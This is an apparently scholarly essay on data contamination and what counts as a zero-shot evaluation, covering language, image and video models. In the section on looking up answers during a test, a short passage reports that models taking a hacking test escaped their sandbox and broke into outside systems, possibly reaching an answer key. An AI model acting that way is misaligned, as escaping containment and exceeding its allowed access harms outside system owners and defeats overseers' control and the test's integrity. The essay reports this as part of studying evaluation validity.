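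Psychologists have the same difficulty when they compare species. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) gives the example of judging which of two boards has more dots. Researchers have given this task to many kinds of animal and to people of different ages, and a simple program can do it perfectly by counting the dots. It is one task if we define it by the correct response, but arguably several if we define it by the method used to solve it.

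The level of detail at which two tasks count as the same has to be fixed before the test and without reference to the model's score. If two tasks counted as the same whenever practice at one was enough for success at the other, zero-shot success would be impossible by definition. Whenever a model succeeded at something new by generalising from its training, its success would show that the task was already familiar. Spiesberger and colleagues avoid this circularity by having a language model compare the texts of the two problems, looking for the same task, a more general task that includes it, or the idea that solves it.

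For Angulo and colleagues, whether two items count as the same task depends on what the tester claims the score shows. They count earlier access to information as contamination only if it lets a model reach the score without the ability the tester says it measures. They ask testers to list in advance the changes that should make no difference to that ability, such as new names and numbers, and to report scores with and without those changes. The ferry and film questions are the same task if the claim is that a model can add durations to clock times, but they can count as different items if the claim is only that the model remembers no answers.

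Even when the level of detail is fixed, some tasks are so common that a match means little. *TRACER* (2026), a system for finding contamination in programming benchmarks, gives each pair of tasks one of four labels instead of a yes or no, then discards generic tasks that would exaggerate the overlap. People also find such boundaries hard to apply. Two outside coders used the categories of Angulo and colleagues to record what published evaluations disclosed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their median agreement was 0.21, whereas one coder repeating the work reached 0.84. The outside coders disagreed mainly about when a category applied, not about what a document stated.

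### An unusual cipher

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "bird" becomes "elug", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "dktf". The operation is the same in both cases, so anyone who can undo one should be able to undo the other.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly decoded 82% of sentences in a shift cipher when the shift was 1 and 76% when it was 3, but only 2% when it was 2, even though the prompt named the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 did well only on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in C4, a large corpus of web text. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that the cipher helps separate the effect of difficulty from that of frequency, because a larger shift takes more steps but isn't necessarily less common. Forums use 13 to hide spoilers,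 for instance, and tutorials use 3 because Julius Caesar did.

Decoding a shift of 2 counts as seen if the task is defined as "decode a shift cipher", but if the task is defined as "decode a shift of 2", it is rare in the pretraining data, though probably not absent. GPT-4's scores suggest that it learned something closer to three separate tasks than to one general procedure.

Later models do better. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 was about equally accurate with shifts of 13 and 12 when the hidden sentence was an ordinary one. When the sentence was less likely, o1 was less accurate with the rarer shift of 12 than with 13, and used far more tokens on it. In *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), the later model o3-mini decoded 98.4% of words across all 25 shifts without an example in the prompt. The three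 common shifts make up only 12% of such a test, so familiarity with them cannot explain the score. The model may have learned the general procedure, or its developers may have included practice at every shift, which is easy to generate by program. Without the training data, we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Descriptions without examples

A corpus can contain the rules of a task but no solved examples. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, call one version of this guideline contamination. Many datasets come with detailed instructions for annotators, and these are often public even when the dataset is not. By Li and Flanigan's definition, a model that has trained only on the instructions has seen no examples, so the task is still zero-shot. But the instructions are information about the task, so a tester who meant to withhold all such information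 from the model can no longer call the task zero-shot.

How much a description helps depends on what else is in the corpus. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on the code of some functions together with examples of their inputs and outputs, and on the code of other functions alone. Given only the name of a function from the second group and an input, the models could often work out the output, though less reliably than with the code in the prompt. The functions tested this way included three invented ciphers. Training on code without input-output examples for any function did not have this effect. Pretraining corpora contain plenty of both rules and worked examples, so a task description without examples may well teach a model something it can use.

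A newly named bird species raises the same issue for images. A CLIP-like model can't connect photographs with a name coined after its knowledge cutoff, so *Neural Catalog* (2025) matches photographs to written summaries of each species. This can work for a new bird because its colours and markings are familiar. It is zero-shot recognition in the older sense, much like the animal attributes that Lampert and colleagues used. If the summary was in the corpus, though, the model has seen a description of the species but no labelled picture of it. Biologists also rename existing species, so the corpus may contain photographs of the bird under an older name, in which case only the label is new.

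A written description can even substitute for missing training images. *If you can describe it, they can see it* (2024) tested a small version of CLIP on the moongate, a circular opening in a garden wall. The researchers used the model to turn random noise into images that fitted a written description of a moongate, then trained it on those images. Its accuracy on moongates rose from 0% to 60%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 58.1% to 56.4%.

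### Translations, restated puzzles and unanswered questions

A translation of a test question is a semantic duplicate if it preserves the problem. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) trained models on translated benchmarks and tested them on the English originals. MMLU scores rose by 5 to 10%, and European languages had more effect than Asian ones. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that conventional detectors can miss this kind of exposure. If the corpus has only *other* questions of the same type in Japanese or French, the model has been exposed to the task type, but the English items are still new.

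A test item published after a model's knowledge cutoff can still have semantic duplicates in older text. Suppose that in a new puzzle, an engineer has to move three robots in a lift that holds one robot at a time. The first robot will damage the second if she leaves them alone together, and the second will damage the third. This is the old puzzle about a farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, which is all over the web. If the lift instead holds all three robots, the engineer needs only one trip, and learning the old solution no longer suffices. The old puzzle is then not a semantic duplicate, however similar the two texts look. A model that has learned the old solution may even do worse on this version.

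A model may have seen a dataset even if the dataset was released after the model's training data was collected. Li and Flanigan discuss FOMC, a dataset on which later versions of GPT-3 did notably well even though it was released after the stated end of data collection for those models. Its creators had tested it on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have trained on those inputs.

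The corpus may also contain a test question without its answer. Li and Flanigan do not count this as task contamination, because an example of a task needs both. This seems right for the ferry question, since training on the wording alone gives the model no information about the answer, 16:25, beyond what is in the prompt. In other tasks, the text reveals part of the answer. Sainz and colleagues give the example of a benchmark in which models find names in Wikipedia sentences. Many of those names are links on the original pages, so a model trained on the pages with their markup has already seen clues to where the names begin and end.

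A translation test contains source sentences and their translations, and either can leak without the other. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes four cases by putting only the source sentences into the pretraining data, only the translations, both together, or both in separate places. Anyone reporting that "the test data were in the corpus" should specify which case they mean.

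### Exposure and memorisation

A model can be exposed to a test passage in its training corpus without memorising it, because its weights do not retain most of the corpus. If the model reproduces a long and unusual test passage word for word, it has almost certainly trained on it, but failure to reproduce a passage does not show that the corpus lacked it.

The small version of CLIP scored 0% on moongates, while a larger version, which OpenAI trained on the same data, scored 79% before any extra training. Either the corpus contained moongates and the small model failed to learn them, or the large model inferred the meaning from related material. In both cases, the small model's failure is weak evidence of what was in the corpus.

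Sainz and colleagues suggest that a benchmark might not give a model an advantage if the model hasn't memorised it, but they call this speculation. Later work on semantic duplicates makes it doubtful. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on duplicates of some items could also raise scores on other items in the same benchmark, which recall of particular answers can't explain. Tests for memorised wording are likely to miss semantic duplicates.

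### Looking up the answer during the test

An AI agent with web access can find the answer during the test, even without earlier exposure to it, so using a recent benchmark does not prevent this once its answers are online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels: the search returns pages that belong to a benchmark, the agent opens a page with the text or source of the question, or it opens a page with both question and answer.

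Wang and colleagues tested agents mostly on medical examinations, which study websites copy widely. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from one benchmark, MedQA. On MedMCQA, another benchmark, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch was right 97.5% of the time when it had opened a page with the answer, but only 61.7% when it had found the question without the answer. The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, so the gap does not isolate the benefit of finding the answer. They estimate that looking up answers raised overall scores by up to 4%.

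This information arrives during what the textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues calls deployment, so it is not leakage into development. The claim that the items were absent from training can still be true. The score may be a fair measure of how well the agent finds answers online, but it is misleading if the tester presents it as a measure of medical reasoning.

Whether an agent can look up the answers also depends on the particular run of a test. As Angulo and colleagues point out, the makers of a benchmark cannot certify that no agent will search for the answers, so each tester has to record what the agent could reach. Cutting off the internet stops ordinary searches, but the answer may also be in the test environment, for example in the later history of a program the agent has to repair. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox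 and broke into outside systems, and accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

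## Language models: test items, paraphrases and practised task types

Developers of large language models knew early on that their training data might contain test items. At first they looked only for copied wording and mostly concluded that the copies made little difference to test scores. Researchers who later trained models on paraphrased test items, or on examples of the same type of task, found larger effects.

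### The first overlap checks

Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark text from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They therefore looked for n-gram overlap (here, runs of up to 13 words that a test item shares with the training data) and compared GPT-3's score on each whole benchmark with its score on the items without a match. The two scores were close on most benchmarks, so they concluded that the overlap had little effect. Li and Flanigan are sceptical because GPT-3 did better on the datasets with overlap than on those without, though the datasets with overlap may have been easier.

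If a tenth of the items have a match in the training data and the model scores 20 points higher on them, the whole benchmark scores 0.1 × 20 = 2 points higher than the unmatched items alone. Those 2 points are the full inflation only if the training data did not also raise the model's score on the unmatched items.

The overlap was large on LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage from a book. GPT-3 had trained on the collection of books that the passages came from, and Brown and colleagues estimated that 57% of the test items were in its training data. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Webson, Raffel and colleagues compared GPT-3 with their own 11-billion-parameter model, T0. T0 scored 18.7% on the standard version of LAMBADA and 40.5% with GPT-3's prompt and version of the text. A GPT-3 model of similar size scored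 72.5%. Webson, Raffel and colleagues suspected that at least part of the remaining gap came from GPT-3's training on the test passages. The two models also differ in design and in the rest of their training data, so we can't tell from the gap how large that part is.

Webson and colleagues trained T0 on prompts for eight types of task and tested it on four others, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It matched or beat the largest GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, with about a sixteenth of the parameters. They also searched for the test data in C4, the web text used to pretrain the underlying model. They found 5.2% of the hypotheses in RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs, and matches for 9.12% of the items in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. They still considered the held-out tasks free of leakage.

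For RTE this is reasonable, because a hypothesis on its own doesn't show whether it follows from the premise. The HellaSwag matches are more concerning, because a web page with the start of a passage probably has its true ending too, and T0's score depends on which ending the model assigns the highest probability.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" reports a similar check, run after training, for FLAN, a model tuned on 62 datasets rewritten as instructions. The paper acknowledges that web documents might have contained individual test examples, but the check found no evidence that the overlap had much effect on the results.

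None of these checks could show whether the *tasks* were new. Webson and colleagues expected common tasks to appear explicitly in web corpora, such as on websites that list trivia questions with their answers. They thought such material probably explains much of zero-shot performance. They also admitted that their own training data might include some of the held-out tasks under another name. For example, one question-answering dataset consists entirely of questions about who or what a phrase refers to, and working that out was one of the four held-out tasks. They kept that dataset out of T0's training but couldn't inspect every other dataset for similar questions.

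### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

A search for copied wording misses most semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for them in the training data of the open-data model Olmo 3, using a 1% random sample of the pretraining data and all the post-training data, about 260 GB of text. They embedded every text and benchmark item, then took the corpus texts with the highest cosine similarity to each item. They used Gemini 3 Flash to flag semantic duplicates among these texts and a larger Gemini model to check the flagged pairs.

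Every item in MBPP, the benchmark of short programming tasks, and 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions, had at least one semantic duplicate. Both figures come from checking the 100 most similar texts in each of five training datasets. Checking only the most similar text would have lowered the CodeForces figure to 28.4%, so a deeper search would probably have found more duplicates. The judge also missed duplicates more often than it accepted false ones. On hand-labelled pairs, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces cases in which the corpus problem was a more general version of the test problem, but accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates.

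The meaning of the 76% depends on how similar two problems must be to count as a match. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs, the problems have different statements but can be solved with the same algorithm. Only 15.3% are near-verbatim restatements. The texts can differ considerably, as in an MBPP example where the test item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, while the corpus text asks for the stretch of a list of integers with the largest sum. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second. A model that made this connection would have learned the algorithm from the corpus, but not how to convert one problem into the other. Many people would consider making that connection part of the ability to program, so for a reader who objects only to leaked answers, the 76% is not the share of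 spoiled items.

ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for instance, who lives in which house. The search also found at least 49.5% of its test items word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training. Among puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model, and have since fixed the error. Those scores rose from 18% to 28.4% during preference training, whose data contained no duplicates, and then to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the last 4.5 points to the duplicates. They are probably right, but the earlier and larger rise shows that post-training can improve the score without duplicates.

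### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates by splitting three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, the "seen" items, and tested it on the original items of both halves. For each benchmark, they also chose a different test in a similar field as a control. If the score rises on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalisation, meaning that the model has improved on the benchmark but not at what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

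The version of MuSR used in the study has 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. Its semantic duplicates keep the chain of reasoning that leads to the murderer but place it in a new story, and some also change the evidence about the innocent suspect. The MBPP duplicates are new Python solutions, and the ZebraLogic duplicates reword the puzzles, shuffle the clues or replace categories such as colours with shapes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

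| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Before | Seen half, after | Unseen half, after | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates, most altered | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
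| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by over 20 points on mysteries whose duplicates it had never trained on, so it can't have been recalling answers. It had probably learned how the mysteries work. A program generates all of them from the same kind of logical tree, so training on 125 solved cases helps with the other 125. This makes it hard to separate exposure to semantic duplicates from exposure to the task type, at least for benchmarks as uniform as this one.

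The result also shows a weakness in the early overlap checks. After training on exact duplicates of half the benchmark, Olmo 3 scored about 87.6% on all the mysteries and 87.3% on the unseen ones. A tester who compared those two scores, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3, would estimate the inflation at 0.3 points, but the score had risen by more than 21 points.

Results on the other benchmarks are less clear. Exact duplicates of MBPP items helped mainly with those same items, while semantic duplicates helped the seen and unseen halves about equally. ZebraLogic paraphrases hardly helped, and combining all three changes lowered the score on both halves to about 28%. Both benchmarks were in Olmo 3's data before the experiment, so some of the "unseen" items were not new to the model.

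Part of the gain came from the quality of the worked answers. Olmo 3 Instruct doesn't write out long reasoning by default, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 solve the items and trained Olmo 3 on Claude's reasoning. When they used a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, the model reached about 82% on MuSR instead of 86 or 87%. Duplicates in a real corpus may come with a good explanation, only an answer, or neither, and the table is a guide only to those with a good explanation.

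### How good were the controls?

The claim that the gains are shallow depends on the control benchmarks, which Spiesberger and colleagues describe as imperfect. The control for MuSR is TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles so hard for Olmo 3 that the model scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%. A model could become noticeably better at detective stories and still fail nearly all of these puzzles. The control for ZebraLogic is ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice at logic grids to help a model answer them.

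HumanEval, the control for MBPP, is the best match of the three because both consist of short Python tasks. After training on semantic duplicates, the model's score rose by almost 12 points on HumanEval, more than it rose on MBPP itself. HumanEval was the only control that was both similar to its benchmark and not too hard for the model, so this result suggests that the model learned something more general about programming. That weakens the claim that the improvement is confined to one benchmark, though it doesn't make the evaluation zero-shot.

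### Contamination at a realistic rate

Half a benchmark is an unusually concentrated diet. To find out what a more natural amount would do, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are. For MBPP, about 40% of the texts in the most similar 0.1% of the data were semantic duplicates, which gives

0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004

or 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each test item. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary post-training examples. In the contaminated version, 500 of these were semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 seen items. In another version, the 500 were exact copies. The scores on the *unseen* half after ten passes through the data were as follows.

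| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates therefore raised scores by 10 to 11 points on items with no duplicate in the training set. The two Qwen models also memorised the exact copies, scoring 99.2% and 100% on the seen half. They still improved on the unseen half, so a model can memorise items and learn the general method at the same time.

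The evidence is firmer for the Qwen models than for Olmo 3. After five passes, Olmo 3's clean and contaminated versions scored equally well on unseen items, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The contaminated Qwen models were already ahead of the clean ones after five passes.

The natural rate of 4 in 10,000 is also debatable. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so they used the rate for MBPP, whose simple tasks are common on the web. An appendix to the same paper mentions only tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP item among some 350 million texts. That is a far lower rate, though it may only reflect how few texts the judge looked at. And because all 125 items had their duplicates at once, MuSR-like mysteries made up 5% of the training examples, repeated ten times. In pretraining, the same material would be spread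 much more thinly. On the other hand, developers now often rephrase documents to get more training text, and Spiesberger and colleagues expect this to make duplicates more common in the corpora of leading companies than in Olmo 3's. I am inclined to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

### Practice at the task type

A model can also score higher on a benchmark because of training data that contain nothing from it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task, and they distinguish it from contamination, which requires leaked test data and is usually accidental. A model can practise answering multiple-choice questions without seeing any from the test, and developers often include such practice deliberately because users want models that can answer questions.

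Their comparison of 56 models rests on a regression, which separates the benefit of more computation from the benefit of being newer:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to pretrain it, and r is the score from guessing. The model only guesses until log C reaches the threshold c, after which accuracy rises with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead disappeared once every model had received the same task-specific fine-tuning.

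The format of the questions explains much of the newer models' lead on MMLU. The usual test lists four lettered options and asks for a letter. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the full answers, without showing the options, the newer models were no better than the older ones. The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more.

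Even a tester who keeps every item secret can reward a model for having practised the format. A later version of a public leaderboard included two benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, partly because its organisers believed that no current model had trained on them. The newer models had a significant lead on both, and the lead again vanished after the fine-tuning.

### Rankings and apparent emergence

Giving every model the same task practice changed their rankings. The 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, where one moved by 21, and by an average of 4.8 on MMLU, where the maximum was 16. Before this practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and EleutherAI's Pythia models, trained on a curated corpus with little task practice, did no better than chance at any size. Afterwards, all three families improved at much the same rate as computation increased.

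Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best score reached with each amount of training computation, before and after November 2023. They measured progress as the area between the two curves, which shrank to a sixth of its size after the adjustment. Some of the progress was real in another sense, because Llama 3 8B matched Llama 2 70B after similar training computation and costs far less to run.

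The adjustment also affects claims about emergence. Researchers call an ability emergent when small models seem to lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. On MMLU, the older models scored at chance until pretraining reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. After training on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, they began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as much. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation before this training and 95% after it.

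Other researchers had argued that emergence is an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. That can't fully explain the jump on MMLU, which remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, a measure based on the probabilities a model gives to its answers. More likely, the smaller models had already learned some of the answers but couldn't use the question format. If so, a sudden rise in a zero-shot score may show only that a model has had enough training on that kind of question, which larger models get from the bigger corpora they usually train on.

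### What the adjustment cannot correct

The method needs suitable training data, which don't exist for many tasks. If a developer has trained its model on private practice data, outsiders may have nothing comparable to train the other models on. The method also takes a lot of computing time. Fine-tuning the models took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, compared with about 400 hours for running all the tests.

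It also assumes that the extra training brings every model to the point where more practice would no longer help. Otherwise, earlier differences in practice would still affect the scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take the closing of the gap on MMLU and GSM8K as some evidence for this assumption, but part of the gap remained on two harder benchmarks. The newer models' lead fell by only 19% on MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question, and by 33% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. When the researchers cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options, like the questions in the fine-tuning data, the adjusted lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The experiment can't show whether the practice material was a poor match for the test or the newer models were really better.

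A lead that is not statistically significant may still exist. In a separate analysis of GSM8K, the researchers estimated the part of the newer models' lead that task practice doesn't explain. The estimate was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a true difference of up to about 6 points in either direction is consistent with the data. The MMLU estimate was more precise, at −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9.

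Fine-tuning every model on the same practice questions can equalise their familiarity with the task, but a model that has memorised test answers will still be able to reproduce them. To control for both familiarity and memorisation, a tester would need new test items as well as equal practice.

### Datasets from before and after training

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from the first GPT-3 to early open models such as LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset was older than the model's training data, and in the other 56 it was newer. Models beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label, significantly more often on the older datasets.

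In 51 of the pairs, the dataset was newer and the model couldn't produce examples of the task when asked. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these. Taken at face value, this would mean that the models' zero-shot ability came almost entirely from having seen the tasks.

Other factors could produce the same pattern. Newer datasets might be harder, so Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models and checked how well smaller, fine-tuned models did on the rest. Release year explained almost none of the variation in those scores. But datasets that are equally easy for fine-tuned models can still differ in difficulty for models without fine-tuning, and the newer datasets included unusual material such as legal wills and central-bank statements. Many of the 51 pairs also involved models without instruction tuning, which were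 poor at following the test instructions. These models also couldn't follow a request for examples, so their failure to produce any is only weak evidence that they hadn't seen any in training.

The evidence on individual tasks is mixed. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions, improved by 14.6% on a sentiment task that had eight examples in its fine-tuning data. It improved by 24.2% on another dataset, CREPE, which had none. On Spider, where models turn questions into database queries, those that reproduced more of the original examples word for word also answered more accurately. Contamination would produce this pattern, but a more capable model might also be better at guessing the names that database designers choose.

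The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its newest models date from March 2023. Later models can do better than chance on tasks with no known exposure. Spiesberger and colleagues found nothing resembling MuSR in the parts of Olmo 3's data that they searched, yet Olmo 3 Instruct scored 66.0% on the two-suspect mysteries before they fine-tuned it. The result for 51 pairs therefore describes an early generation of models and does not set a limit on what language models can do without exposure. The comparison by date is still a useful warning sign, but a drop on newer datasets can't be attributed to exposure without other evidence.

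### The words in the corpus

The weakest kind of exposure is to a benchmark's vocabulary, and even this is related to scores. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well the words of a corpus match those of a benchmark, ignoring their order. If Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is that word's share of the corpus, their measure is the unigram cross-entropy:

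UCE = − Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

The unigram cross-entropy between a benchmark and a corpus is low when the benchmark's common words are also common in the corpus. Suppose a benchmark consists only of the words "heat" and "metal", in equal numbers. If each word makes up 1 in 1,024 words of corpus A, each contributes 10 bits and the average is 10. If "heat" is equally common in corpus B but "metal" makes up only 1 in 4,096 words, "metal" contributes 12 bits and the average is 11. A model trained on corpus A is therefore predicted to do better on the benchmark.

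To test this, Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on four public collections of web text, using the same training recipe each time, and tested them zero-shot on ten benchmarks. Collections with a lower cross-entropy gave higher accuracy on every benchmark. C4's words were a closer match for HellaSwag and for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, than those of the other two main collections, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Models trained on C4 did better on both benchmarks, as the measure predicted, even though C4 is older and researchers usually regard it as lower in quality.

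Those collections differ in much more than vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also varied how well the words matched the benchmarks within a single collection. They kept the 20% of documents whose words best fitted seven target benchmarks and trained on the same number of tokens as before. For a model with 1.34 billion parameters and documents from FineWeb-Edu, the cross-entropy fell from 11.32 to 10.93 bits and average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose from 59.1% to 61.9%. Accuracy on four other benchmarks changed much less. The relationship between cross-entropy and accuracy varied by collection. Each bit of reduction was associated with a gain of about 14 points on the target benchmarks with DCLM, where they tried several degrees of filtering, and about 8 points with FineWeb-Edu.

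Leaked test items could explain some of this, since a corpus that contained a benchmark would match its vocabulary very well. Kim and colleagues searched samples of up to a million documents per collection for runs of 13 words from the benchmarks. For nine of 12 benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items had a match in any sample. For MMLU and two question-answering sets, SciQ and BoolQ, the share was up to 1.4%, 4.9% and 11.3% respectively. BoolQ's matches matter less because that test supplies the matching passage in the prompt anyway. Leaked items may have contributed to the SciQ and MMLU scores.

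They then removed the overlap in two ways. Leaving out the matching test items changed the gain from filtering by at most 0.05 points. Removing the matching documents from DCLM, then filtering and training again, left 3.40 of the original 4.13 points. Copied text therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the gain. However, like the early overlap checks, these searches could have missed semantic duplicates. A filter that prefers documents with HellaSwag's vocabulary may also select more texts with its subjects and style, including practice at similar tasks, and these may cause the gain rather than the vocabulary itself.

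Cross-entropy did not predict which collection was best for tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English. The experiments also mostly used models without post-training, with answers scored by probability, and whether the effect survives post-training is unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest rewording the benchmarks to find out how much depends on the exact wording. If a model's advantage survived the rewording, familiarity with the original wording alone could not explain it.

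## Image and vision-language models: classes, concepts and visual domains

In 2017, researchers compared the classes that image classifiers had learned in pretraining with the classes in zero-shot tests, and found that many "unseen" test classes had appeared in pretraining. CLIP's pretraining has no fixed list of classes, so researchers have had to count concepts in the training data, or retrain the model on edited versions of that data, to find out what its zero-shot scores depend on.

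### Unseen classes that were in ImageNet

In the mid-2010s, a zero-shot image classifier usually had two parts. A network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes turned each picture into features, a list of numbers describing it. A second model learned to match these features to descriptions of classes, such as the animal attributes that Lampert and colleagues had collected. Researchers kept the test classes out of the second model's training data but treated the pretrained network as a ready-made tool. Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, objected that extracting features is part of training, so the network should not have trained on the test classes either. They compared the test classes of four datasets with ImageNet's list, then re-split each dataset so that no test class was among the 1,000. The table gives the average accuracy of ten methods, in per cent.

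| Dataset | Contents | Test classes in ImageNet's 1,000 | Old split | New split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA | Animals | 6 of 10 | 69.8 | 53.6 |
| aPY | Animals and objects | 7 of 12 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| SUN | Scenes | 6 of 72 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| CUB | Birds | 1 of 50 | 47.6 | 47.2 |

In AWA, the collection by Lampert and colleagues, the supposedly new animals included the chimpanzee, the giant panda and the hippopotamus, which the network had already learned to recognise from labelled photographs. Every method did worse on the new split, by 8.7 to 19.7 points. Xian and colleagues also found that on the old splits, every method was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the others.

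Leakage may not explain the whole fall. The new splits have fewer training images, because Xian and colleagues set some aside for another test, but this probably matters little, since CUB also lost a fifth of its training images and its average hardly changed. The new test animals may also be more difficult to recognise, which is harder to rule out. On aPY, eight of the ten methods did better on the new split, although more than half of the old test classes had been in ImageNet, so the choice of classes can outweigh the effect of the overlap.

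The overlap also affected comparisons between methods. SYNC had the best average rank on the old splits, while ALE had the best on the new ones. SYNC's published score on SUN, 62.8%, used features from a network pretrained on Places, a scene dataset that shares classes with SUN. With ImageNet features, SYNC scored 59.1%.

A longer version of the study, *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017), added a replacement for AWA with freely licensed images. AWA's original images were not public, so researchers had only precomputed features and could not compute new ones with a different network.

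Xian and colleagues also tested the models with both the training classes and the new ones as possible answers. ALE's accuracy on the new animals fell from 59.9% to 16.8%, and the accuracy of Lampert and colleagues' method fell from 44.1% to zero. The models tended strongly to label new animals as training classes. A zero-shot score can therefore depend heavily on which classes are included as possible answers.

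### The same problem in video

Similarly, researchers who study human action recognition in video usually pretrained on Kinetics-400, a large collection of labelled clips, and then chose "unseen" test classes at random from smaller datasets. *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues, 2021) reports that 70 of the 101 classes in the UCF101 dataset overlap with Kinetics, as do 29 of the 51 in HMDB51. In a third dataset, Olympics, 13 of the 16 classes overlap, which leaves too few for a test.

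Comparing class names would have missed some of these overlaps, such as "typing" in UCF101 and "using computer" in Kinetics. Gowda and colleagues also ran a Kinetics-trained network on the test videos to see which Kinetics labels it gave them, and checked the matches by hand. They kept "pizza tossing" as an unseen class because nobody tosses the dough in the Kinetics clips of people making pizza.

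A new split placed every overlapping class on the training side. All six methods scored 1.1 to 8.9 points lower on it than their average over ten random splits of the same size. The method with the smallest drop used a network whose developers had already removed overlapping classes from Kinetics, as one would expect if leakage had inflated the other scores.

Gowda and colleagues describe three of the older methods as using hand-crafted motion features, which need no pretraining, but these methods still lost between 5.6 and 8.4 points. If they used those features in this comparison, pretraining on Kinetics can't explain their losses, and the new test classes must be harder, or less like the training classes, than a random selection.

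### Captions without a class list

Both remedies move the overlapping classes to the training side and test on the rest. This requires a list of the classes in pretraining and enough test classes that are not on it. CLIP's corpus has no such list. A photograph captioned "our day at the zoo" may show a flamingo that the caption doesn't mention, and another caption may mention a flamingo that isn't in the picture. OpenAI's search queries covered all of WordNet, so there may also be few everyday classes that the model hasn't seen.

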